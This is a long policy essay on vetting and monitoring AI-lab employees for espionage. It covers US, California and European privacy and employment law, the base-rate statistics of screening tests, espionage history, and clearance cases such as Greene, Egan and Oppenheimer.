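An employer covered by both ICRAA and California's law on credit reports must get the written authorisation that ICRAA requires. In *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018), a case about a bus company's background checks, the California Supreme Court rejected some employers' argument that the two laws overlapped too confusingly for courts to enforce ICRAA.

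A person affected by a lab's mistake can recover her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, although the $10,000 minimum isn't available in class actions. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) describes a case in which tenants sued their landlord over background reports. The tenants had got their homes and didn't allege any errors in the reports, but the California Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue without proving harm. A lab with a defective consent form could therefore owe money even to people it had hired and treated well.

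California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) fits badly with continuous vetting. Federal law lets an employer get permission once for checks throughout a person's employment. A 2019 California bill would have expressly allowed the same under ICRAA, and its findings described the change as necessary. The bill failed, and the Legislature last amended ICRAA's section on authorisation in 2010. A lab that pays an agency to keep checking its staff would be safest asking for a new authorisation before each report.

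The law also limits what background-check reports contain. Federal law lets a background-check agency report convictions of any age, but California generally forbids reporting them after seven years, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Employers that a government regulator explicitly requires to check are exempt from this limit, so a federal vetting mandate could let labs learn more. California also restricts credit checks, but Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) lists an exception for jobs with access to proprietary or confidential information, which most of a lab's technical staff have.

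ICRAA has a large gap because its main duties concern reports by outside agencies. A lab's own investigators can study an engineer's travel, family and online posts without sending her a report. If they collect records of arrests, lawsuits or tax debts, California *Civil Code section 1786.53* requires the lab to give her a copy within seven days unless she has waived that right. If the lab then decides against her because of those records, it must give her a copy even if she waived the right. The section doesn't cover foreign contacts, which a counterintelligence team would probably most want to know about.

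### Should counterintelligence findings be secret?

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) asked Congress to override ICRAA so that technology companies could check their employees for foreign influence. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer and co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. He argued that the act in effect prevents these checks, because a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. He also asked Congress to make counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks compulsory for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

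Lyons's worry about disclosure is reasonable. If a report showed that a foreign government's recruitment programme was secretly paying an engineer, sending him a copy would warn both him and the programme. But ICRAA allows the check, and it has two exceptions that Lyons doesn't mention. A lab that suspects a person of misconduct doesn't have to notify her or send her a copy, so the act only bars secret checks on people the lab doesn't suspect. FindLaw's text of the act also lets an agency withhold some sources, such as a former colleague, when a person asks to see her file, although she may be able to obtain them if she sues.

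Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes two narrower solutions. The government could keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Or Congress could override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar laws for defined sensitive AI jobs, without changing other workers' protections.

Either solution could allow a lab to turn someone down on evidence she never sees. Suppose an investigator confuses an engineer with someone of the same name who studied at a Chinese military university. She could probably correct the mistake in an afternoon if she saw the report, but if the lab receives only a recommendation to deny her access, neither she nor her manager will know what to correct. California's *Civil Code section 1786* lists accuracy, relevance and fairness to the individual among the act's aims, and the right to a copy is one of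 the main ways the act serves them.

The government treats candidates for its own clearances better than this. When it refuses someone, it gives them written reasons, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to reply. Lyons' argument supports a much smaller change than the one he wants. Withholding a particular finding may protect an investigation, but a spy learns almost nothing from a notice that the lab checks everyone in a certain job for foreign influence.

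### Other privacy rights in California

The state constitution's privacy right covers methods that ICRAA does not. Under the *Hill* decision, an employee has to show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion. The employer can respond that a legitimate interest justified the intrusion.

In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the California Supreme Court rejected a privacy claim by two women whose employer had hidden a camera in their shared office. The director of the home for abused children where they worked had installed it because someone was using a computer there to view pornography at night. The court accepted that he had intruded on the women's privacy, but found that he had a good reason and had switched the equipment on only after they went home. A lab could defend a narrow investigation of a suspected theft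 in much the same way. Constant recording of everyone would be harder to defend, although a clear policy would help by lowering the level of privacy staff could reasonably expect.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied fully to employees since January 2023, while most other states' general privacy laws exclude them. The CCPA requires large companies to tell staff what data they collect and why, and to keep the collection reasonably necessary and proportionate. Staff can ask to see their data, correct errors and sometimes have it deleted. However, the right to see specific pieces of data excludes data generated to help ensure security, so a lab could argue that an engineer has no right to see her insider-risk score.

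Attempts to pass a broader California law on workplace surveillance failed in 2025. AB 1331 would have kept monitoring tools out of places such as break rooms and changing rooms. The "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. But new CCPA regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. They require companies to assess the risks of using software to systematically observe employees and infer how reliable they are or how they are likely to behave, as some insider-threat software does.

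Other states have focused on the use of AI in employment decisions. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports significant developments in Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois in the first half of the year. But in April, a federal court suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI act in a case brought by xAI. The law firm also describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which concerns whether federal consumer-reporting law covers a company that sells AI-generated scores of job applicants. If it does, a lab that buys risk scores on its staff may have to handle them as it would a background report.

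### Lie detectors and work computers

Federal law is much stricter about lie detectors than about most other forms of vetting. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed amid doubts about the tests' accuracy, bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie detector test or punishing them for refusing. A lab therefore can't introduce the routine polygraphs that some intelligence agencies use.

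The Employee Polygraph Protection Act makes an exception to its ban on polygraphs for investigations of a specific loss, such as one from theft or industrial espionage. A lab may then ask an employee to take a polygraph if she had access to the missing property and the lab reasonably suspects her of involvement. The lab must first explain its grounds in writing, and it can't dismiss her for the result or for refusing the test without other evidence.

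The Employee Polygraph Protection Act exempts government employers. It also lets federal agencies give lie detector tests to employees of Defense Department contractors for counterintelligence purposes, so the government might be able to test engineers at a lab with Pentagon contracts even where the lab couldn't.

Employers have far more freedom to monitor their own computers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids intercepting messages or accessing stored ones without authorization. But it allows interception if someone in the conversation consents, and it lets the provider of a messaging system read the messages stored on it. Staff commonly consent by accepting a computer-use policy on their first day.

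In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not confidential because she had sent them from a work computer after her employer warned staff that it might inspect their messages. An engineer who wants legal advice on reporting a danger is safer asking for it from her own device and account.

### European law on monitoring

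Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. An employee's consent is seldom valid, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. A lab would usually have to show that monitoring was necessary for a legitimate purpose and that the employee's interests didn't outweigh that purpose. It must also tell staff about the monitoring, collect no more data than it needs, and assess the risks before starting any high-risk monitoring.

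Stricter conditions apply to health information, and a company may use criminal records only where the law specifically allows it. A lab would struggle to justify giving a form modelled on the SF-86 to every recruiter and accountant. Employees can ask for copies of their data, including an investigator's notes about them, although a lab can withhold material whose release would damage a criminal investigation.

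The European Convention on Human Rights adds a right to respect for private life and correspondence. It binds governments, not companies, but governments must make sure their courts protect employees adequately. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week and then showed him 45 pages of transcripts, including exchanges with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It fired him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

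The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him by eleven votes to six. A company's rules, it held, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judges directed national courts to consider:

- whether the employer had told the employee clearly and in advance that it might monitor messages;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and whether it read the contents or only recorded who wrote to whom;
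- what reasons it had, with stronger ones needed for reading the contents;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- what safeguards she had, especially against the employer reading her messages without warning.

The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the company gave Bărbulescu notice of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. A ban on personal messages was not a warning that someone would read them.

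Secret surveillance can be lawful in Europe. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras at supermarket tills because the manager reasonably suspected large thefts and filmed for only ten days. British law has also become somewhat more favourable to security teams. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that needs to use personal data to prevent crime or protect national security no longer has to weigh the interests of the people concerned each time, though it must still show that the use is necessary.

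### One engineer in San Francisco or London

Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab's new model failed a safety test. The lab suspects an engineer of leaking the result, and its security team wants to scan her work messages, personal phone and public posts.

A lab in San Francisco can almost certainly read an employee's work messages if its policy warned her that it might. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act permits this, and the warning weakens any claim under the state constitution. The CCPA still requires the lab to have told her what it collects. Other laws, including those that protect whistleblowers, determine whether the lab may dismiss her for what it finds.

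In London, the lab would have to explain why it needed to read the messages. It could first check who had opened the test results, then look only at messages from the relevant days. If it searched everyone's messages whenever a story appeared, as OpenAI's leak-tracing tool reportedly can, it would struggle to show that a less intrusive method would not work. Under UK interception law, a business should also make reasonable efforts to tell people who use its systems that it may monitor them.

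Her personal phone has much better protection in both cities. In San Francisco the lab needs her permission. She may have given some when she installed software that lets the lab manage the phone, but only for what the policy described. An investigator who used a saved password to open her private email would probably break federal and state law. California also generally bars employers from asking for personal social media accounts, but they may ask for material they reasonably believe relevant to an investigation of misconduct, which could include a suspected leak. In London, unauthorised access to the phone would be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. If she agreed only because she feared dismissal, her consent would be unlikely to count under data-protection law.

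In San Francisco, the lab may read her public posts, as anyone may. If it hired an agency to turn them into a report on her character, ICRAA would normally require the lab to notify her and get her authorisation, but the exception for suspected misconduct would probably apply here. In London, the posts are personal data even though they are public. The lab would need a legitimate reason to compile them, and a single suspected leak would hardly justify searching ten years of her opinions on politics and religion.

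### When someone steals the files

The scientists in *Nelson* also worried that their answers could leak, citing 788 data breaches at 17 federal agencies over three years. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a breach is possible whenever the government stores information, but that the mere possibility was no reason to stop the checks.

In 2015, four years after the ruling, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people. OPM ran most of the government's background investigations, and the hackers had used a login from KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out some of them. US officials suspected China. The stolen files included SF-86s and SF-85s, the latter being the form at issue in *Nelson*. The hackers took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them like a password. They also took the Social Security numbers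 of 1.8 million people who weren't applicants themselves, mostly applicants' spouses and partners.

The victims got little from the courts. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a union's argument that the government had violated a constitutional right by failing to protect the files, but allowed claims under the Privacy Act to continue. The government and KeyPoint agreed to a $63 million settlement in 2022, or less than three dollars for each person whose data the hackers took. Only people who could show a financial loss were eligible for payment.

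A lab that followed the SL5 draft would build a smaller collection of the same kind. Its files could show which engineers had debts or relatives in a hostile country, and which could access the weights. A spy could use them to decide whom to bribe or threaten. In California, employees could sue for fixed damages if someone stole their unencrypted data because the lab had failed to take reasonable care of it, but damages wouldn't protect their relatives from threats.

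## Do vetting and monitoring catch insiders, and what happens to people wrongly flagged?

Employees who answer a lab's questionnaires and accept its monitoring take on these risks so that the lab can find spies and saboteurs. How often the lab succeeds depends on how accurate its methods are, and even more on how many spies and saboteurs there are.

### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait a test is meant to detect. If one employee in a thousand is a spy, the base rate is 0.1 per cent. Even a fairly accurate test will then flag mostly innocent people, because there are 999 innocent employees for every spy.

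The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the best-known worked example of screening for spies. It imagines testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph, which records heart rate and similar signs while an examiner asks questions. Private labs mostly can't use polygraphs, but the arithmetic is the same for any screening test. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the council's committee expected of any real polygraph. The index is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect test. At 0.90, the test rates a random spy as more suspicious than a random loyal employee nine times out of ten.

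The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a reading must be to count as a failure. The committee worked out what would happen at two thresholds.

| | Low threshold (most spies fail) | High threshold (few loyal staff fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

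With the low threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the high threshold, eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and have a passed test on file, even though the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly.

The chance that a flagged person is a spy follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

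P(spy, given a flag) = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of spies the test flags and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. At the committee's low threshold, *s* is 0.80 and *f* is about 0.16.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, two of them spies. The base rate is again 0.001, so the formula gives 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5 per cent. The lab would flag about 320 innocent people, nearly a sixth of its staff, and on average 1.6 spies. At the high threshold, where *s* is 0.20 and *f* is about 0.004, it would flag about eight innocent people. But if the test's results for the two spies are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of missing both.

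A test that catches 80 per cent of spies would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,250 innocent people at the lab for a flagged employee to be more likely a spy than not. The committee's hypothetical polygraph wrongly flags about one in six.

The same test is much more useful after a known breach. Suppose someone has copied a secret file and only ten people could have opened it. The base rate is now one in ten, and the formula gives a 36 per cent chance that a person who fails is the culprit. That isn't proof, but it is about 70 times higher than the chance when everyone is tested. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold.

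The committee added that its conclusions apply to any method of similar accuracy. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for a private SF-86 or for the risk scores that insider-threat software produces. Checks that establish a fact, such as whether a university awarded someone a degree, are less exposed to the problem than attempts by a lab to predict betrayal from a person's debts, moods or relatives.

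The committee thought that unauthorised disclosure, including what it called "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. The same is likely true of labs. Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking in a single round, while prosecutors have brought only a handful of cases against suspected spies at AI companies. A lab's programme to catch spies will therefore mostly catch people who made unauthorised disclosures, some of which will have been about a danger.

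### How many spies had passed vetting?

Courts convicted 80 people of spying against the United States between 1982 and September 1999, according to *DOD Personnel*, Schuster's (2000) testimony to Congress for its audit agency, the GAO. All 80 had undergone background investigations and held clearances. Nineteen had access to top-secret information, according to the 1999 GAO report behind her testimony, also titled *DOD Personnel*.

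The results are less uniform in a wider count, Herbig's (2017) *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which covered 209 people and was done for the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. When they began their offences, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Twelve of the 62 had lost their access but remembered or had kept classified material, and another 22 relied on an accomplice who had, or once had, access. Among people who started after 1990, 43 per cent had no clearance when they began, partly because Herbig counted offences such as illegal exports and acting as a foreign agent, which don't require classified information.

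These figures can't show that vetting is useless. People usually need a clearance to obtain government secrets, so most of those who betray secrets will be cleared whether vetting works well or badly. Nobody knows how many spies the system turned away. The Defense Department alone had about 2.4 million cleared staff when Schuster testified, so proven spies were extremely rare among the people who passed.

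Most spies were honest when they joined and turned years later, so an initial background check would have had nothing to find. In 1997 a commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reviewed research on post-war espionage. The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* names two rare exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already working for foreign intelligence services when the government hired them. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Defense Department's personnel agency, DHRA, also attributes the fact that so many damaging spies held high clearances to people changing over time.

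The commission concluded that standard investigations and reinvestigations had little chance of catching spies. It wanted more frequent checks of financial and criminal databases, focused on people in the most sensitive jobs. The government later adopted continuous vetting, but for its whole national security workforce, and the SL5 draft would regularly rescreen even recruiters and accountants.

Poor investigations could instead explain the failures. Schuster's colleagues examined 530 investigations that had led to top-secret clearances in early 1999, and 92 per cent lacked information in at least one of the nine required areas. In 16 per cent, investigators had found a possible problem, such as a large debt or a criminal record, but had not followed it up. A lab might do better than an agency with a backlog of 600,000 cases, but even a thorough investigation doesn't help much if it addresses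 the wrong question, and it can't reveal a decision that an employee hasn't yet made.

Much of what investigators learn comes from the person they are investigating. The Moynihan Commission cites a 1996 study of cases in which investigators found incriminating information. In 81 per cent of those cases, the person had supplied some of it in an interview or on the questionnaire. Interviews with neighbours took the most time and money and were among the least productive. The National Security Agency, which tests applicants with polygraphs, told the White House in 1993 that voluntary admissions during testing produced over 95 per cent of its information about people who failed to meet the clearance guidelines.

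This is good evidence that questionnaires and interviews reveal past drug use and unpaid bills, but much weaker evidence that they find spies, who have the strongest reason to lie. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii who gave secrets to a Chinese graduate student, was required to report his foreign contacts. According to Herbig, he hid their affair by changing her name on the form to a man's. Reporting rules like those the SL5 draft would impose at SenL-3 also depend on workers reporting honestly.

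Polygraphs have a mixed record of catching spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed two during that time. Cuban intelligence gave practice tests to Ana Montes, who went on to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. But routine testing helped catch Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, and the investigation that followed led to his arrest 13 months later. To judge the harm done by routine testing, one would need to know how many innocent officers failed in the same period.

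### Does watching behaviour work better?

Insider-threat programmes look for warning signs at work as well as in a person's past. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases of insiders sabotaging their employers' computer systems. Colleagues had considered 57 per cent of the saboteurs disgruntled. Studies like this are the basis for NIST's advice that personnel records can help to identify insiders.

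The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many disgruntled employees never commit sabotage. If one in six people at the hypothetical lab were unhappy at any given time and the lab had two saboteurs, a search for disgruntled staff would on average find one saboteur and more than 300 unhappy people who weren't saboteurs.

The largest test of behaviour-based detection took place at US airports, where the Transportation Security Administration began training officers in 2007 to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. In 2013, after the agency had spent about $900 million, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the evidence, including four meta-analyses covering more than 400 earlier studies. It found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. One of the meta-analyses, by Bond and DePaulo (2006),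 put average accuracy at 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding.

The airport result doesn't transfer directly to a lab, because an officer sees a stranger for a few minutes, while a colleague may notice a change over months. Software can also compare an employee's activity with her past activity. But researchers seldom have records of real spies to test such software on, and many use artificial ones. A popular version of Carnegie Mellon's simulated data contains 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious. That base rate of 7 per cent is 70 times that of the invented lab. If a detector caught 80 per cent of insiders and flagged 16 per cent of innocent people, about 27 per cent of its alarms would be correct in the simulation and about 0.5 per cent in the lab. An impressive result on the simulated data may therefore be a poor guide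 to how the product would perform in an office.

Monitoring also affects workers who aren't hiding anything. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance on average, and found that monitoring slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

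Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) got similar results from a meta-analysis of 70 samples on electronic monitoring. They also found slightly more rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour at work where employers monitored staff, with a correlation of about 0.09, but some employers may have started monitoring because staff were already breaking rules. An experiment by Thiel and colleagues (2023) avoids this problem. They gave about 200 American employees a task on which they could cheat and told half of them that they were being monitored. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. Fair treatment weakened the effect.

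There is, however, good evidence that monitoring can reduce theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants before and after they installed software that looked for theft by waiters. Detected theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7 per cent. The software looked for a few specific tricks that leave clear traces in the till, such as reusing one customer's bill for another. A lab's closest equivalent is an alarm that goes off when someone copies an unusually large file, which is much more likely to work than software that searches messages for a bad attitude. No study has measured whether either kind of monitoring reduces theft from AI labs.

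### Deterrence, narrower access and blackmail

Defenders of vetting can accept all of this and still reply that vetting is also meant to deter spying. A spy who expects an investigation may not apply, and an employee who knows that the lab logs every download may decide not to take a file.

The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some people and encouraged others to confess, but said this benefit depends on people believing in the test, whether or not it works. It found strikingly little scientific evidence on what strengthens or weakens deterrence. Agencies have no record of the people whom vetting deters, and none has hired comparable groups with and without vetting to see which contains more spies.

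Deterrence can also come with a false sense of safety. In one set of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs that the Defense Department reported in 2001, only 290 people, or 3 per cent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. A failure rate that low implies that the threshold for failing was so high that most spies would pass. Yet the National Research Council found that many officials believed passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. A lab could make the same mistake with employees who had passed its private version of the SF-86, and watch them less closely than it should.

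The case for narrowing access is easier to assess. If each employee is equally likely to become a spy, halving the number of people who can reach the weights also halves the expected number of spies among them, however inaccurate the vetting is. A lab can count those people without asking them about their debts. Vetting helps the lab choose who gets access. Just Security adds that vetting gives labs an alternative to excluding foreign researchers altogether, because those who pass can continue their work.

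It is harder to tell how well vetting finds people who are open to blackmail. Among Herbig's cases since 1990, the most common motive was money (28 per cent), followed by divided loyalties (22 per cent), then disgruntlement and a wish to please someone. Coercion wasn't among these leading motives, but the figures cover only people who committed an offence, so they leave out anyone who refused a blackmailer's demands or whom vetting kept away from secrets.

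Telling an employer about an affair or a debt can protect an employee, because a blackmailer can no longer threaten to reveal it. This works only if she can disclose it without losing her job. For decades, US agencies denied clearances to gay people, partly on the theory that spies could blackmail them. The policy made exposure more harmful, which gave blackmailers a stronger threat. In 1995, President Clinton ended denials based solely on sexual orientation.

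The Moynihan Commission describes a similar failure involving James Hall, a soldier who spied for the Soviet bloc. Hall had reportedly gone to a military assistance programme about his drinking, but he didn't go back after a counsellor warned him that attending could damage his career. Nobody can say whether treatment would have changed what he did, but the commission thought that confidential help would almost certainly prevent some espionage. That is a reason for a lab to keep its counsellors separate from its insider-threat team.

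### How the government judges a flagged employee

A flag can harm an innocent employee long before anyone makes a formal decision. Several hundred CIA officers once had unresolved polygraph results. They kept their jobs, but their careers stopped, in some cases for years. An official review of FBI security, quoted by the National Research Council, called their position "practical suspension". If the 2003 committee's calculations are even roughly right, nearly all of them were innocent of spying.

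Private employers' lie detector tests had produced far more errors. Before Congress restricted these tests in 1988, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered some harm at work after wrongly failing one, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The government kept its own polygraphs, but in 2006 the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using them to screen people when it had no specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

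When a flag leads to a formal review of a clearance, officials apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has set the criteria for most federal decisions of this kind since 2017. Its thirteen guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct;
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
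- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

Each guideline lists facts that count against a person and facts that can outweigh them. Large unpaid debts raise a concern, for example, but officials may set it aside if the debts came from a medical emergency and the person is making an honest effort to repay them. SEAD 4 also bars officials from drawing a negative conclusion solely because someone has had mental health counselling.

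Officials must then consider the "whole person". They weigh how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, its circumstances, the person's age and maturity at the time, and whether she took part voluntarily. They also consider her motives, any rehabilitation, how vulnerable she is to pressure, and whether she is likely to repeat the conduct. An engineer who used cannabis as a student and stopped ten years ago should do better than one who used it last month and lied about it.

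This standard is fairer than a score because it gives a person credit for explanations that no algorithm would check for. It also leaves officials a great deal of discretion, and SEAD 4 requires them to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Doubt therefore counts against the person flagged, rather than helping her as it would in a criminal trial, even though someone flagged by routine screening is almost certainly not a spy.

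According to a 1993 study cited by the Moynihan Commission, more than 96 per cent of the Defense Department's clearance decisions were favourable. The harm falls on a small minority, whose recourse depends largely on two Supreme Court cases.

### Secret accusers: *Greene v. McElroy*

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a private company in Maryland that made flight simulators for the armed forces. The government accused him of associating with communists. Most of the allegations concerned his former wife's friends and politics, along with his own meetings with Soviet officials, which he said were attempts to sell them his company's products. A review board cleared him in 1952. The following year the Secretary of the Navy overruled it, and his company, which needed the Navy's business, let him go. Greene couldn't find other work in aeronautics and became an architectural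 draftsman at about a quarter of his former salary.

Greene had hearings, but the government called no witnesses. Officials relied on confidential reports he never saw, from informants whose names he never learned. Some of the board members judging him hadn't met the informants either.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must show him the evidence so that he can try to prove it untrue. Warren thought this especially important when the evidence comes from people whose memories might be faulty or who might be lying out of malice or jealousy. The Court held only that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a clearance programme that denied people the right to confront their accusers. It did not rule that the Constitution guarantees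 that right in clearance cases.

President Eisenhower responded to the ruling in Greene's case with a 1960 executive order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and an opportunity to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential informants and classified evidence. The ruling and the order still help an engineer at a defence contractor, but they wouldn't help one at a frontier lab that held no classified contract.

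### Limited review: *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

A fair hearing inside an agency is especially valuable because the courts offer little recourse afterwards. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington state that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, his failure to disclose two earlier convictions, and his drinking. He replied that he had paid his debt to society for the convictions and that alcohol had not been a problem in the previous three years. The Navy rejected his explanation and, since every job at the base required a clearance, dismissed him.

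Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could not decide whether the Navy had judged him correctly. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one, whether it had followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved him to another post. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that a clearance decision is a prediction about future behaviour that outsiders aren't equipped to judge.

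Research on polygraphs and background investigations gives little reason to think that agencies predict betrayal well, so their expertise is a weaker argument for letting them decide who gets cleared than it seems. A better argument is that officials should decide because they will have to answer for the damage if a person they cleared turns out to be a spy. But that responsibility also gives them a strong incentive to refuse doubtful cases, since hardly anyone notices a mistaken refusal.

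Some decisions can still be reviewed. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided four months later, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims. Congress has since created a separate procedure for people who lose a clearance in retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. But when an agency makes an ordinary mistake about someone's finances or friends, that person can usually appeal only within the agency.

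### When opinions counted as evidence: J. Robert Oppenheimer

The best-known clearance case, Oppenheimer's, shows what can go wrong even with a long hearing and famous witnesses. Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and then advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his clearance and sent him 24 charges. All but one concerned his ties to left-wing and communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly before 1947, and a false story he had told security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The government had known most of this when it cleared him during the war and again in 1947. The last charge was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

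A three-member board heard the case over about four weeks in April and May 1954. Its members had studied FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers weren't allowed to see. The FBI was also tapping his telephone and passed on information about his discussions with his lawyers. The AEC's counsel could surprise witnesses with documents from years earlier, while the defence had to rely on memory.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role, and thought his lack of enthusiasm had slowed the project. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners voted four to one against him, a day before his consulting contract and clearance would have expired. In the majority opinion, the commissioners relied on his associations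 and "fundamental defects in his character", and said they had not relied on his advice about the bomb.

That disclaimer is hard to accept in full. His old associations hadn't changed since the AEC cleared him in 1947, while his opposition to the bomb was new and had made him powerful enemies. The false story was a legitimate security concern that a fair board could have weighed heavily. But because the case against him included his technical advice, it was impossible to tell how much the rest had mattered.

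In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's work, found that the AEC had broken its own rules and run a biased and unfair process.

No SEAD 4 guideline makes professional disagreement a ground for refusing a clearance. But the guideline on personal conduct covers poor judgement and unwillingness to follow rules, and a hostile official could describe a stubborn dissenter in those terms. A lab's insider-threat team could describe a researcher who had argued for delaying a model the same way, and the team's files might never become public.

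### A flagged employee at a private lab

Suppose our engineer is one of the 320 innocent people flagged at the invented lab. If she worked for the government, ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) would require the officials handling her case to treat her with "fairness, dignity, and respect". She would normally get written reasons, a chance to reply and an internal appeal.

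A wrongly flagged lab worker in California is probably an at-will employee, so the lab can dismiss her at any time for any lawful reason, or for none, without holding a hearing or explaining its decision. She could sue if the real reason was unlawful, such as her race or her making a legally protected report, or if the lab denied her a process her contract promised, but not merely because it sincerely mistook her for a security risk. Background-report laws may entitle her to a copy of an outside agency's findings, but they don't require the lab to accept her corrections.

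The personnel controls in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* include no hearing or appeal for someone whose access the lab suspends. An employee who works entirely inside a Red Zone could have nothing to do the day after she loses access, much like the CIA officers in practical suspension.

She would be better off in London once she had worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal. British employees need two years' service, falling to six months in January 2027. The lab would have to show that it had a fair reason and followed a reasonable procedure, which normally means telling her the allegations and hearing her reply. A tribunal can give the employer some latitude on security without simply taking its word.

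An American lab can answer that the engineer is free to work elsewhere, which is reasonable as long as other labs judge her separately. If four labs each wrongly flagged 16 per cent of innocent people and their errors were independent, all four would flag only about one innocent person in 1,500. But if the labs use the same questionnaire, criteria and vendor, their errors will tend to fall on the same people. If the errors overlapped completely, about one innocent person in six would be shut out of all four labs. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic have already contributed to a common draft standard, which is meant for many companies to follow.

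Her position would then resemble Greene's. He lost his profession as well as his job because one customer controlled access to nearly all the work. The labs could have the same effect without exchanging names if their application forms asked whether another lab had ever suspended the applicant's access. California makes it a crime to use a false statement to stop a former employee from finding work, but the statement "we withdrew her access" would be true.

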